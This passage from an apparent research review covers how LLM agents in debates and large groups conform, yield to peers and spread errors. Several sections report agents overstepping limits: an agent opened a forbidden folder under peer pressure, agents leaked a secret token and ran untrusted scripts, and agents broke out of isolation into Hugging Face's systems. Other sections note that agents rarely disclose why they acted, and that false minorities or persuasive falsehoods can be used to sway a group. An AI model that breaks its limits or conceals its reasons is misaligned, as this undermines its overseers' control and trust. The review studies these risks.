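Hu and colleagues' theorem comes closest to covering misreadings, because its latent concepts are interpretations of the task. But it assumes that the right interpretation is the one most likely to produce both the task and the correct answer, and Hu and colleagues note that this may hold less well for very ambiguous tasks. An instruction such as "(2,3)" is equally likely under both numberings, so you can't tell from the message alone which one is meant.

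Some benchmark questions are ambiguous. Wynn and colleagues cite a CommonSenseQA question that asks what a product that doesn't last has a reputation for doing. The options include "wear out", "fall apart" and "disintegrate". Several are defensible, so an agent has to guess which one the question's writer had in mind. CommonSenseQA was the only one of the three benchmarks on which debate lowered accuracy for all ten groups. This fits the idea that agents argue badly about intended meanings, but the benchmarks also differ in many other ways.

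The most direct evidence on misread questions still comes from Pitre and colleagues, who labelled a set of failed debates and found that failed correction was far more common than misreading the question. That study analysed transcripts of debates that had already ended. A controlled test would start agents on different readings of an ambiguous instruction whose intended meaning the researchers know, and compare debate with voting and with reconsideration.

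Such a test could well reproduce Hao and colleagues' gradient. If three of five warehouse drivers count from the bottom, the other two will probably join them, and if all five count that way from the start, they will have nothing to debate. The drivers also couldn't settle the question themselves, because the dispatcher decides what "(2,3)" means and isn't in the debate.

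## What makes an agent give way, and how much is the resulting agreement worth?

The debate experiments counted how often agents switched to a peer's answer, but mostly could not show what in the peer's message made them switch. The resulting agreement is some evidence that the agents are right if good arguments persuaded them, but much weaker evidence if they switched because of labels or because others already had.

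Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) studied both individual changes of answer and the agreement they lead to in *Who Convinced Whom?*. They used three small open models (Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B) and 2,400 questions about knowledge and reasoning, moral judgement, and requests that an assistant might have to refuse. Three copies of one model answered each question and then debated it for three rounds. A control condition replaced debate with reconsideration for the same number of rounds. For 700 of the questions, such as whether a school should group pupils by ability, there is no reference answer, so the researchers could measure only whether agents changed their answers.

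### Deciding before explaining

A debating agent writes out its reasoning before stating its answer, so readers of the transcript will tend to assume that the reasoning led to the answer. Batra and colleagues tested this on responses where an agent had changed its answer. They went back to the point where the agent had read the latest messages but not yet written anything, and made it answer immediately. They then checked whether this forced answer matched the changed answer.

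| Changed answers that the forced answer already matched | After reading peers | Reconsidering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 35.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% |

In about half to two thirds of the cases where an agent changed its answer during a debate, it would have given the new answer without writing any reasoning. When an agent kept its answer, the answer it was forced to give without reasoning was the same 97% to 99% of the time in both conditions.

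Some of the gap between the two columns is unsurprising. An agent that reconsiders alone has received no new information, so a new answer has to come from what it writes or from chance. The test suggests that the explanation an agent writes is often a poor guide to why it changed its mind. Debating agents may still be responding to arguments, since a model can weigh an argument while reading it, before it writes anything.

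In one control, the researchers inserted Qwen's reasoning about an unrelated question before the forced answer, and the gap between the conditions shrank from 43 points to under 5. They conclude that text which merely looks like reasoning doesn't preserve the effect. But most of the shrinkage came from the agents reconsidering alone, whose rate rose from 22% to 48%, while the debating agents' rate fell only from 65% to 53%. It isn't clear why unrelated reasoning would make solo changes easier to predict.

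### What carries the influence

Suppose an agent first answered X and a peer answered Y. Batra and colleagues measured how a message changed

m = log p(Y) − log p(X),

where p is the probability the agent gives to each answer. Adding 1 to m multiplies the odds of the peer's answer, relative to the agent's own, by about 2.7.

For Qwen, seeing only the peers' answers raised m by 0.59, multiplying the odds by 1.8. Seeing their reasons with the final answer line removed raised m by 1.31, multiplying the odds by 3.7. Seeing the full messages multiplied the odds by 7. The reasons therefore accounted for about 69% of the influence on Qwen and 60% on Gemma. These shares may be somewhat too high, because an argument can reveal its conclusion even without the last line.

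This agrees with Hao and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o adopted a wrong answer more often when it came with a plausible argument. Agents respond to reasons, but that helps only if they can tell good reasons from bad ones.

The researchers also swapped the labels on two responses without changing their wording, so that a peer's text appeared as the agent's own previous answer and vice versa. This multiplied the odds in favour of the text now labelled as the agent's own by 2.1 for Qwen, 3.0 for Llama and 3.7 for Gemma. Moving the text to another place in the prompt made almost no difference. A preference for its own earlier view makes an agent harder to persuade, whether that view is right or wrong. It could also make a bad concession last. If the warehouse dispatcher gives in and writes the driver's numbering into its notes, it may later defend that numbering as its own.

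In another test, the prompt described the peer as a professor or an ordinary member of the public, and the peer's record on similar questions as strong, poor or unknown.

| Effect on the odds of the peer's answer | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor instead of member of the public | × 1.1 | × 1.0 | × 2.2 |
| Strong record instead of poor record | × 1.8 | × 2.4 | × 6.7 |

A peer described as a professor with a poor record was less persuasive than a peer with no description. Putting record above status is sensible, but the agent couldn't check the record, which was only a phrase in the prompt. An agent that can write its own introduction could claim a strong record without having one.

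Batra and colleagues also traced how peers' messages influence an answer inside the model. Models draw on earlier text largely through a mechanism called attention. Blocking all attention to the disagreeing peers' messages removed their effect in Llama and Gemma, but only about 80% of it in Qwen, where most layers carry information forward in a different way. A monitoring tool that tracked only attention would therefore miss some of the peers' influence on Qwen.

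### Who yields to whom

Every agent in those debates ran on the same model as its peers, so the results can't show whether some models are more persuasive or others easier to persuade. *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) compared seven open models from four developers. The models labelled texts as positive or negative and remarks as sarcastic or literal, and answered commonsense questions with yes or no. Each model judged each item ten times and explained its choices. When two models disagreed, one saw the other's answer and explanation alongside its own and decided again.

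The researchers scored influence from 0, where the peer has no effect, to 1, where the agent always switches. Most scores were above 0.5, so a single dissenting peer was often enough to make an agent switch. Influence depended more on the listener than on the speaker, with average scores varying almost twice as much between listeners (a standard deviation of 0.19) as between speakers (0.10). Google's gemma-27b gave way the most on all three tasks, with average scores from 0.78 to 0.89, but it was also one of the more persuasive speakers.

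A model's consistency when working alone didn't predict how firmly it would hold its position. On the sarcasm task, gemma-27b gave the same label all ten times for about 98% of the texts, but its average score as a listener was 0.89. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b gave mixed labels for 58% of the texts and was the hardest to move, with a score of 0.28. Across the three tasks, the more consistent models tended to yield more, with a rank correlation of 0.61. But there were only four models, and gpt-oss-20b probably accounts for much of the correlation.

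Model size didn't predict the outcome either. When Laustsen and colleagues paired large and small models from the same family, the smaller Gemma and Llama models were at least as persuasive as the larger ones. Qwen was the only family in which the small model had little influence on the large one.

In an older experiment, by contrast, larger models were generally more independent. Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, built BenchForm, a set of 3,299 reasoning questions, and had an agent answer after six scripted peers had all given the same answer. The share of initially correct answers that the agent kept despite two kinds of misleading history rose from 19.6% for Qwen2-7B to 57.6% for Qwen2-72B.

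The two results may conflict less than they seem. Resisting six peers is different from resisting one, and Weng and colleagues counted only answers that started out right. A weak model's right answers include more lucky guesses, which can change on a second attempt even without peer pressure. BenchForm has no control in which models reconsider their answers without peers, so some of the apparent effect of model size may reflect ability.

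The history that BenchForm gave the agents mattered too. The table shows averages for the largest model in each of five families, all from 2024.

| What the six peers did | Initially right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|
| Gave a wrong answer | 23.5% |
| Gave right answers in earlier rounds, then a wrong one | 31.3% |
| Gave wrong answers in earlier rounds, then the right one | 47.2% |

In the last row, the agents abandoned a correct answer even though all their peers gave it. Weng and colleagues count this as conformity, but it looks more like distrust. Nobody told the agents which earlier answers were wrong, so they seem to have judged the group's record for themselves and then relied too much on that judgment. The rate ranged from 27% for GPT-4o to 70% for Llama3-70B.

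### When disagreement makes an agent firmer

Hearing the opposite view sometimes makes an agent more likely to repeat its own. Laustsen and colleagues found that exchanges backfired in this way in an average of 7% to 15% of cases, depending on the task, and in more than 40% for some pairs of agents. On the sarcasm task, qwen-72b hardly moved towards llama-70b's view (a score of 0.13) and, in the cases that backfired, moved strongly away from it.

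Much of qwen-72b's resistance depended on having its previous response in the prompt. When the researchers removed that response, llama-70b's influence on it rose from 0.13 to 0.76. When they instead removed both models' explanations but kept their labels, the influence rose to 0.53. A peer's explanation can therefore pull an agent away from its answer, while the agent's own explanation can help it resist. Llama-70b, by contrast, yielded as readily without its previous response as with it, and slightly less readily without the explanations.

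The researchers also swapped the responses of llama-70b and gpt-oss-20b, so that each model saw the other's answer and reasons as its own. Llama-70b became harder to persuade, and gpt-oss-20b became easier. Both models gave more weight to gpt-oss-20b's reasons, whichever model was presented as their author. So the models respond to the quality of an argument, at least as they judge it, as well as to the label on the message.

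More persuasive reasons aren't necessarily more accurate. The exchanges improved performance mainly on sarcasm, the hardest task, and generally worsened it on sentiment, the easiest. Agents that switch too readily would produce this pattern, because most first answers to an easy question are already right. All seven models were compressed versions, each exchange lasted one round, and the averages give rare combinations of labels the same weight as common ones. The scores are therefore a poor guide to how often agents would switch in a working system.

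### Does arguing make agents more confident?

Agents could settle a disagreement by deferring to whichever of them is more confident, but this works only if the more confident agent is more likely to be right. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) measured how models rated their chances of winning as a debate went on.

| Average stated chance of winning | Opening | Closing |
|---|---|---|
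| Two different models | 72.9% | 83.3% |
| Two copies of one model | 64.1% | 75.2% |
| Two copies, told that the odds are even | 50.0% | 57.1% |

If one side has to win, the two sides' estimates of their own chances should add up to 100%, for an average of 50%. Copies of the same model started above that average and finished at 75%. Rational agents with a common prior would have moved towards agreeing on who was ahead. Each row summarises 120 observations from a contest, and agents seeking a joint answer may behave differently. Still, the result is a reason for caution about using confidence to decide who should yield. If the dispatcher and the driver spend three rounds arguing about where the parcel is, both may end up more certain even though neither has looked at the other's map.

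Confident falsehoods can also persuade a third agent. In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Agarwal and Khanna (2025) had one agent give the correct answer to a factual question while another vigorously defended a false one. A third agent, running on the same model, judged between them. The study tested five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Even the smaller ones could persuade the judge to choose the false answer, and the judge was often highly confident in it. A system that accepts confident verdicts without further checks would accept these errors too.

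### Argument and example

Agents may also respond to what their peers do. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had found a way to exchange messages. In one message, an agent acknowledged that the attack was outside the task's scope but added, "task impossible, peers doing it."

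Check Point, a security company, tested whether seeing peers break a rule leads an agent to break it too. Laurmaa, one of the company's engineers, describes the experiment in *AI agents fall for peer group pressure*. Laurmaa identifies the model only as "a leading frontier model" and recommends a Check Point product at the end of the article.

The agent had to write a financial report but needed a file from a folder its instructions told it not to open. To obey, it had to say it was blocked and ask for help. Before each step, it read scripted messages from ten teammates. The researchers ran the experiment in two series with different baselines.

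| What the teammates did | Opened the folder | Baseline for that series |
|---|---|---|
| Insisted that the restriction had been lifted | 11% | 33% |
| Argued that opening it would cost less than leaving work blocked | 9% | 33% |
| Asked the agent to return a favour | 17% | 33% |
| One agreed to the rule, then broke it | 48% | 33% |
| Four agreed to the rule, then broke it | 74% | 44% |
| Eight agreed to the rule, then broke it | 98% | 44% |

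Arguments for breaking the rule made the agent more likely to follow it. Scripted messages from teammates who had switched to breaking the rule made the agent much more likely to break it too, even though the teammates gave no reason and didn't ask it to do anything. In a follow-up, messages from agents that really had broken the rule were just as influential as the scripted ones.

Simple imitation doesn't explain this, because the agent broke the rule less often when its teammates said that the folder was no longer off limits and that some of them had opened the file themselves. The more influential teammates, unlike these, had first accepted the rule. Laurmaa suggests that a reversal may signal new information. That would be a reasonable inference, since someone who accepted a rule and then dropped it may have learned that it no longer applies. The driver in the aisle example similarly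 worked out what the dispatcher must have known from the numbers it announced. But the scripted teammates had learned nothing, and even if the first of eight teammates had a good reason, the other seven would add little evidence if they were only following the first.

Check Point adjusted the scenario so that the agent would break the rule about half the time without pressure. An agent this evenly split is probably easier to sway in either direction, so these percentages don't estimate how often agents break rules at work.

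Open requests can also succeed. TechRadar's *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts* describes a test by AE Studio in which coding agents had to repair a program while protecting a secret token. A forum of other agents offered the solution, but to join it, the coding agents had to hand over the token and run an untrusted script. They gave up the token in 15% of 181 trials and ran the script in 24%, compared with 2% and 0% on ordinary forums. One of the models tested, GPT-6.1-Sol, refused in all 50 of its trials. The forum's agents may have succeeded because they offered something the coding agents needed to finish their task, whereas Check Point's teammates asked the agent to repay past help.

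Agents rarely mention this kind of influence. In more than 400 violations that followed a teammate's reversal, Check Point's agent never cited a teammate, and about 90% of the time it gave no explanation. Asking afterwards doesn't reliably help. When Weng and colleagues questioned two models about answers that had followed the group, Llama3-70B acknowledged being influenced in 160 of 254 cases, but Qwen2-72B did so in only 7 of 260. In AE Studio's test, 8 of the 43 agents that gave up the token told their users unprompted, and all 43 acknowledged it when asked directly. An agent may therefore be able to report what it did but not why it did it.

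### How many opinions do three agreeing agents represent?

Three agents that agree may represent three separate judgements or one judgement that two of them have copied. Batra and colleagues measure the difference with the number of effective voters. Let ρ be the correlation between two agents' being right. It is 0 if one agent's success tells us nothing about the other's, and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. For three agents,

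effective voters = 3 / (1 + 2ρ).

The number of effective voters is the number of independent agents whose average score would vary as much as the average of the three correlated agents. It is three when ρ = 0 and one when ρ = 1.

Suppose three agents vote and each is right 70% of the time. If they are independent, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. If they are always right or wrong together, the majority is right only 70% of the time. The table covers the cases in between, assuming that the agents share a single answer with probability ρ and otherwise answer independently. The last column is for yes-or-no questions.

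| Correlation ρ | Effective voters | Majority is right | A unanimous answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 78.4% | 92.7% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 74.2% | 76.1% |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 70.8% | 70.9% |
| 1 | 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |

As the correlation between agents rises, unanimity loses its value as evidence much faster than the vote loses accuracy. Three agents that agree are very likely to be right if they are independent, but at a correlation of 0.9 their agreement is hardly better evidence than one agent's answer.

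Batra and colleagues ran some debates for twelve rounds. On questions where the agents had initially disagreed, the three debating agents ended up as only 1.02 to 1.07 effective voters, depending on the model, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 in the control, where agents reconsidered alone. By then, 94% to 99% of the debating groups were unanimous, compared with about 36% of the control groups. Debate removed independence that was already limited. Across all questions with a reference answer, even agents that never talked amounted to only 1.3 to 1.6 effective voters after three rounds.

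A low number of effective voters isn't a fault in itself. Ideal reasoners who pooled all their evidence would also end up as one effective voter, because they would all agree, but their shared opinion would be better informed than any they started with. The question is whether debating agents' opinions improve comparably as the agents lose their independence.

| After three rounds | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
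|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy compared with a vote on the first answers | +1.2 points | +0.5 points | +1.2 points |
| Unanimous wrong answers compared with the control | +3.1 points | +7.4 points | +3.6 points |

The improvement was small, and Llama's was within the margin of error. These comparisons leave out questions where at least one response had no readable final answer. Including them would make debate look about three points better than the vote, mainly because unreadable answers were most common in the first round and were counted as mistakes.

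Debate can increase unanimous errors without changing accuracy. If two of three agents start with the same wrong answer, a majority vote would already be wrong. Debate often leads the third agent to adopt that answer too, which removes the dissent that might have prompted someone to check. When groups that started with a two-to-one split became unanimous, they settled on the original majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time. Debate entrenched errors more often than reconsidering alone did. For Qwen and Llama, when the first majority was wrong, 76% of debates ended with all three agents giving that same wrong answer, compared with 54% and 43% when agents reconsidered alone.

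These results come from small models in one debate format. Larger models may stay more independent, as the GPT-5.6 groups in Qian's study did on political and social questions. But Laustsen and colleagues found that even models with around 70 billion parameters often yielded to a single peer.

Copies of one model are likely to share a default reading, so when they misread an instruction, the number of effective voters may be close to one before anyone speaks. If three drivers that are copies of one model agree about "(2,3)", their agreement is hardly better evidence of what the dispatcher meant than one driver's reading.

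## How does a shared error persist in a large group of agents?

When 300 agents agree, their number looks like evidence that they are right, but they may all be repeating the judgement of two. Such copying is fairly easy to check for among three agents and harder to check for in a large group. Economists showed in 1992 that such copying can happen even when everyone reasons perfectly.

### When the third agent ignores its own evidence

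Suppose a warehouse has hundreds of drivers, none of which knows whether row 1 is at the top or bottom of the floor plan. Each driver gets one private clue, such as a faded label, that points to the right answer 70% of the time. The drivers choose one after another, and each can see the earlier choices but not the clues behind them. A driver whose evidence is evenly balanced follows its own clue. The right answer is "top", but the first two clues point to "bottom".

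1. The first driver's clue points to "bottom", so it chooses "bottom".
2. The second driver's clue also points to "bottom", so it makes the same choice.
3. The third driver's clue points to "top". It can work out that the first two had clues for "bottom", so the odds of "bottom" are 7/3 × 7/3 × 3/7 = 7/3, a probability of 70%. It chooses "bottom" too.
4. The fourth driver realises that the third would have chosen "bottom" whatever its clue was, so the third choice contains no information. The fourth driver is therefore in the same position as the third, and so is every driver after it.

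Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) named this an informational cascade in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. A cascade begins when a person's best choice, after seeing what others did, is to do the same regardless of their own information.

With these clues, the first two drivers are both wrong 9% of the time and both right 49% of the time. Otherwise their clues cancel out, and the next two drivers start in the same position. The group therefore ends up wrong with probability 0.09/(0.09 + 0.49), or about 16%. A driver that used only its own clue would be wrong 30% of the time, so copying helps. But if 101 drivers voted on their own clues without seeing each other's choices, the majority would be wrong less than 0.01% of the time. Adding more drivers to the queue doesn't reduce the 16% because their choices don't reveal their clues.

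A cascade is also fragile. If three later drivers reported clues for "top", instead of just their choices, the evidence would favour "top" by three clues to two, even if hundreds of drivers had already chosen "bottom". This kind of error lasts only while agents share their conclusions without their evidence. Three reports are enough only if agents know, as the fourth driver does, how little evidence a copied choice adds. An agent that mistook 300 copied choices for 300 clues would need far more contrary reports.

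### The pull of the majority

Language-model agents often follow a majority even when neither option is more correct than the other. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia measured this in ten models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2026). Each agent in a group started with one of two meaningless options, "k" or "z". A program then repeatedly picked an agent at random, showed it a list of the others' current choices, and asked which option it wanted to support. The agent had no memory and didn't see its own previous choice. The prompt contained no instruction to agree with the others, but it did refer to them as the agent's "friends".

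In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached complete agreement in all 20 runs, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. The difference comes down to how strongly each model responds to a majority. If N₊ agents support the first option and N₋ the second, out of N in total, the balance of opinion is

m = (N₊ − N₋) / N.

The probability that the next agent chooses the first option is approximately

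P(m) = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1].

The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 in an S-shaped curve, so P rises from near 0 to near 1. The only number fitted to each model is β, called the majority force. Agents choose at random when β is 0 and always join the majority when β is very large.

Suppose 30 of 50 agents support "k", so m = 0.2. This lead tends to grow only if the next agent is more than 60% likely to choose "k".

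| Majority force β | Chance that the next agent chooses "k" | What tends to happen to the lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | It shrinks |
| 1 | just under 60% | It shrinks very slowly |
| 2 | 69% | It grows |
| 3 | 77% | It grows quickly |

The threshold is β = 1. Physicists use the same formula in the Curie–Weiss model of a magnet, in which each atom tends to point the same way as most of the others. The formula fitted nine of the ten language models well, but GPT-3.5 Turbo leaned slightly against small majorities.

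This doesn't mean that the agents value agreement, because they had almost nothing in their context except the list of choices to base an answer on. Results were stable when the researchers reworded the prompt, especially for the stronger models, but every version showed agents a list of choices and asked them to pick one.

### What the size limits mean

For most of the models, the majority force (β) weakened as the group grew, but a larger group needs a stronger force to become unanimous. Even when everyone agrees, an agent picks the other option with probability 1/(1 + e^(2β)). At β = 2 this is 1.8%, so a group of 50 will have about one dissenter at any moment and a group of 1,000 about 18. To keep the expected number below one, β has to exceed about ½ ln N, which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

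A model's critical size is the group size at which its majority force falls below that requirement. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia estimate it at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its critical size at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tested. A group larger than the critical size becomes unanimous only by a rare coincidence, and the average time this takes grows exponentially with the number of agents.

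These figures are limits on unanimity, and most of a group can still share an error after it exceeds its limit. At Llama 3 70B's limit of 30 agents, the formula puts about 96% of them on the same side. The majority disappears only in larger groups, where the force falls below 1.

The critical size rose steeply with a model's score on a general knowledge test. Large groups of stronger models therefore seem more likely to stay in agreement, whether or not they have settled on a good choice. This may not conflict with the BenchForm results of Weng and colleagues, in which larger models were better at keeping a correct answer against six peers. A stronger model is more likely to know the answer to a BenchForm question, but knowledge can't help it choose between "k" and "z".

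### Why a large group stays where it is

To reverse a consensus, a group has to pass through an even split, and until it gets there, dissenters tend to return to the majority faster than new ones appear. Suppose 50 agents with a majority force of 2 all support "k". If one happens to choose "z", it will almost certainly go back to "k" the next time the program picks it. Each dissenter makes the next a little more likely, but even when 20 agents support "z", the next agent picked will choose "k" 69% of the time.

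A larger group needs more of these unlikely steps in a row. In the magnet model, if β stays at 2, every ten agents added make an even split about 26 times rarer relative to near-consensus. The expected time to escape a shared error therefore grows exponentially with the number of agents, and a group of 100 could keep the error for longer than anyone would run it. The majority force weakens as the group grows, which offsets some of this, but for models like GPT-4 Turbo it weakens slowly.

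With "k" and "z" nobody minds which option wins. In a follow-up, *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) used 100 pairs of opinions on which models do have preferences, mostly political ones. They tested nine models, including GPT-5-mini and a small version of Gemini 2.5. The formula needed one more term, h, for the model's own preference:

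P(m) = ½ {tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}.

A group can get stuck on the option its members like less when β is above 1 and their preference h for the other option is small enough. At β = 2, h must be below about 0.27. An agent with a preference near that limit would choose its favoured option 74% of the time if the others were evenly split, but a group of such agents could remain on the other option almost indefinitely.

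Groups of 50 agents running Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, always moved to "gender self-identification" when they started evenly divided between that and "biological sex classification". When 90% started on "biological sex classification", nearly all the groups stayed there. But groups always moved from fossil fuels to renewable energy, whatever the starting split, because the model's preference was strong enough to overcome the majority. Groups could get trapped on the less favoured side for more than 60% of the opinion pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with Gemini, and about 30% with the GPT model. When simulations began with 95% of agents on the less favoured side, the groups mostly stayed there or recovered as the formula predicted.

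The researchers call the trapped state "misaligned", by which they mean only that the group holds the opposite of what it would choose from an even start. On a disputed political question, that isn't the same as being wrong. But the result suggests how a group could keep a factual error, if knowing the right answer acts like a moderate preference for it. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) describes follow-up preprints which suggest that models also conform to incorrect answers and unsafe values.

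### How many agents it takes to turn a group

Agents that never change their answer can push a group out of a consensus. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) first let groups of 24 agents form a convention. A program repeatedly paired two agents at random, and each chose one of ten letters as a "name". Both gained points if their choices matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent could see the results of its last five encounters but wasn't told that it belonged to a larger group.

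All four models reached a common name, three of them within about 15 rounds. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached one. This task was easier than the picture-description games in which models failed to develop a shared shorthand, because the agents chose from a short list of options and received a score after every choice.

The researchers then added a committed minority, a few agents that always used a different name. They report that such minorities can impose their name on the whole group, and give several earlier estimates of the size required:

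- 10% to 40% of the population in theoretical models;
- 25% in laboratory experiments with people;
- 30% to 40% in studies of gender conventions in corporate leadership;
- as little as 0.3% in some observed changes to language and social customs.

This range is too wide for any single percentage to be a safe rule for AI agents. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues' formula suggests what the percentage depends on. The table uses the formula to show how many stubborn agents are needed to make the consensus collapse in a group of 50 ordinary agents that have settled on one option.

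| Majority force β | Ordinary agents have no preference | Ordinary agents lean towards the stubborn agents' option |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 6 |
| 3 | 17 | 13 |

In the last column, an agent facing an evenly split group would choose the stubborn agents' option 60% of the time. The number of stubborn agents needed grows in proportion to the group, so a group of 500 would need about ten times as many as a group of 50. The researchers' own experiments showed similar variation. For some opinion pairs, stubborn agents making up less than 10% of the group were enough, while in one demonstration with Gemma the researchers used 35 to turn a group of 50. The group stayed on its new option after the researchers removed the stubborn agents.

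The formula is the same whether the minority is right or wrong, so an attacker could use a temporary minority to establish a falsehood, and a developer could use one to remove it. But a handful of informed agents may be enough to correct a panel of 20 and far too few to correct a group of 2,000. They also have to stay stubborn, and in the debate experiments, outnumbered agents with the right answer often gave way.

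The right-hand column is more encouraging because informed agents need fewer allies if they can give the others even a slight reason to prefer the right answer. With a weak majority force, one agent can be enough. A bare list of choices gives no such reason, so these experiments probably understate what a few agents could do by presenting evidence. However, an agent responds only to the opinions it sees, so a minority that posts more often can look like a majority, as De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues point out.

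### False information without a liar

An error can also enter a group through something an honest agent has read. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) gave false passages to some members of a group in which no agent was trying to deceive. They tested three open-weight models on questions about common sense, facts and morality. A false passage relevant to the question lowered a single agent's accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points. Irrelevant passages, true or false, lowered it by at most 6 points in all but one case.

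They then ran debates among three agents, in which none, one, two or all three had read the passage. For comparison, they also took a majority vote among three agents that had the same exposure but didn't talk to each other.

When only one of the three agents had read the misinformation, debate was never significantly better than voting without debate. On moral questions, debate followed by a vote was 7 to 12 points worse. The two agents that hadn't read the passage would have outvoted the third, but debate gave it a chance to persuade them. A group may therefore seem to resist misinformation only because most of its members haven't seen it.

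When two or all three agents had read the passage, debate often beat the vote, by up to 24 points under the same voting rule. Discussion seems to have helped some agents notice that the passage was wrong. Still, debates in which every agent had read it scored 16 to 45 points lower than a single agent that hadn't.

Misinformed agents had more influence because they disagreed more often and because of when they spoke. When an uninformed agent disagreed with a misinformed one, it was no more likely to adopt that agent's answer than any other dissenting peer's. Others adopted the misinformed agent's answer in 24% to 62% of cases when it spoke last in each round, and in 0% to 17% when it spoke first. A false claim may therefore do more damage in a long chain of agents if it arrives late.

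True information seemed to spread better than false information on the common-sense questions. One correctly informed agent gave the group 48% to 81% of the benefit of informing all three agents, while one misinformed agent caused only 25% to 28% of the harm of misinforming all three. The gap was smaller on factual questions, and one of the three models showed none. This supports the idea that a few informed agents can correct a group, at least when the group is small and the informed agents offer evidence, not just a different choice.

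Agents that had already accepted the falsehood were still hard to correct. In groups of five, only 10% to 36% of the misinformed agents that started out wrong had the right answer by the end. When these groups decided correctly, they mostly did so by outvoting the misinformed agents. Warning agents in the prompt that the extra information might be unreliable recovered up to 18 points in voting debates, without measurably worsening results when the information was true.

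For the debates, Becker and colleagues used only passages that two models had confirmed as supporting the intended wrong answer. On the common-sense and moral questions, these passages lowered a single agent's accuracy three to seven times as much as the excluded passages did, so typical false documents probably do less harm. Becker and colleagues didn't test groups larger than five, so their results don't show whether a false passage read by 100 of 300 agents would spread like one read by one agent in a group of three.

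### Drift among agents that already agree

A group can also move away from a view that all its members held at the start. NERDS (2026), a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, summarises an experiment that Coppolillo, Manco and Aiello published in *PLOS One*. The experimenters gave agents the same view on a polarising topic and had them discuss it over several turns. The agents often moved away from that view rather than reinforcing it in each other, frequently towards liberal positions. Standard tests that question one model at a time didn't detect this bias.

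Earlier studies got different results when like-minded agents talked to each other. In *Polarization of Autonomous Generative AI Agents Under Echo Chambers* (2024), the agents became more extreme. In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (2024), agents playing Republicans moved towards the model's default view even in conversations with other Republicans, and agents playing Democrats did much the same. The new result matches the second study. An assigned opinion exists only in the agent's instructions, whereas the default comes from training, so agents may gradually drift back towards the default as the conversation gets longer.

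In Ashery and colleagues' naming game, when only two names were available, agents with no history chose each about equally often, but groups still settled on one of them much more often than the other. The researchers attribute this to how agents respond to particular histories of success and failure, which their first choices don't show.

A preference too small to notice could have a similar effect. Suppose that β = 2 in De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues' formula, and that each agent picks one option 52% of the time when the group is evenly split. A tester who asked one of these agents 100 times could not distinguish its preference from chance. But an approximate calculation suggests that 50 such agents, starting from an even split, would settle on the favoured option about 61% of the time, and 1,000 agents about 90% of the time. Random fluctuations matter less in a larger group, so a tiny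 bias is more likely to decide the outcome.

For a misread instruction, this means a developer could test one driver, find no clear habit of counting from the top or the bottom, and still end up with a thousand drivers that all count from the bottom.

### Arbitrary choices and factual ones

The experiments on large groups left out much of what working agents have. Öz (2026) notes in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* that the agents choosing between two letters had no correct answer, memory, reward or unequal information, and that their choice had no consequences. The roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged messages during the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face had a task and could read what others had written. A record of earlier messages might remind such agents why they rejected an error, or it might show each newcomer hundreds of copies of the error. The two-letter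 experiments can't distinguish between these possibilities.

Whether a correct answer exists matters most. If two options are equally good and all the agents have to pick the same one, an agent should follow the majority, and those who choose later don't have to work out a choice for themselves. But if one option is wrong, the size of the majority is useful evidence only to the extent that its members judged the options independently.

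A question that starts as a matter of convention can later have a right answer. Before a warehouse has any order sheets, its drivers can number the rows from either end, and a new driver should copy the rest. Once a sheet lists a parcel at (2,3), with the 2 meaning the second row from the top, drivers that count from the bottom are wrong, even if there are 300 of them. A driver that sees only the other drivers' choices can't tell whether there is a right answer.

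## What makes discussion correct more errors than it spreads?

An agent that ignores other agents avoids being misled by a mistaken majority, but it also misses their corrections. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) measured both effects in 23 open-weight models. Each model first answered a question alone. The researchers then told it that several peers had all given a different answer, which was wrong if the model had been right and right if it had been wrong. A model's resistance is the share of its right answers that it keeps, and its receptivity is the share of its wrong answers that it corrects.

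Five of the six prompting methods they tested made the model answer immediately. On each of three benchmarks, results for these five and the unmodified prompt lay close to a straight line, with higher resistance accompanying lower receptivity. The same trade-off appeared within almost every model. The strongest published method, Weng and colleagues' reflection prompt, raised resistance by 7.9 points on general-knowledge questions but lowered receptivity by 15.3. It therefore helps overall only if an agent that is right meets a wrong group nearly twice as often as an agent that is wrong meets a right one.

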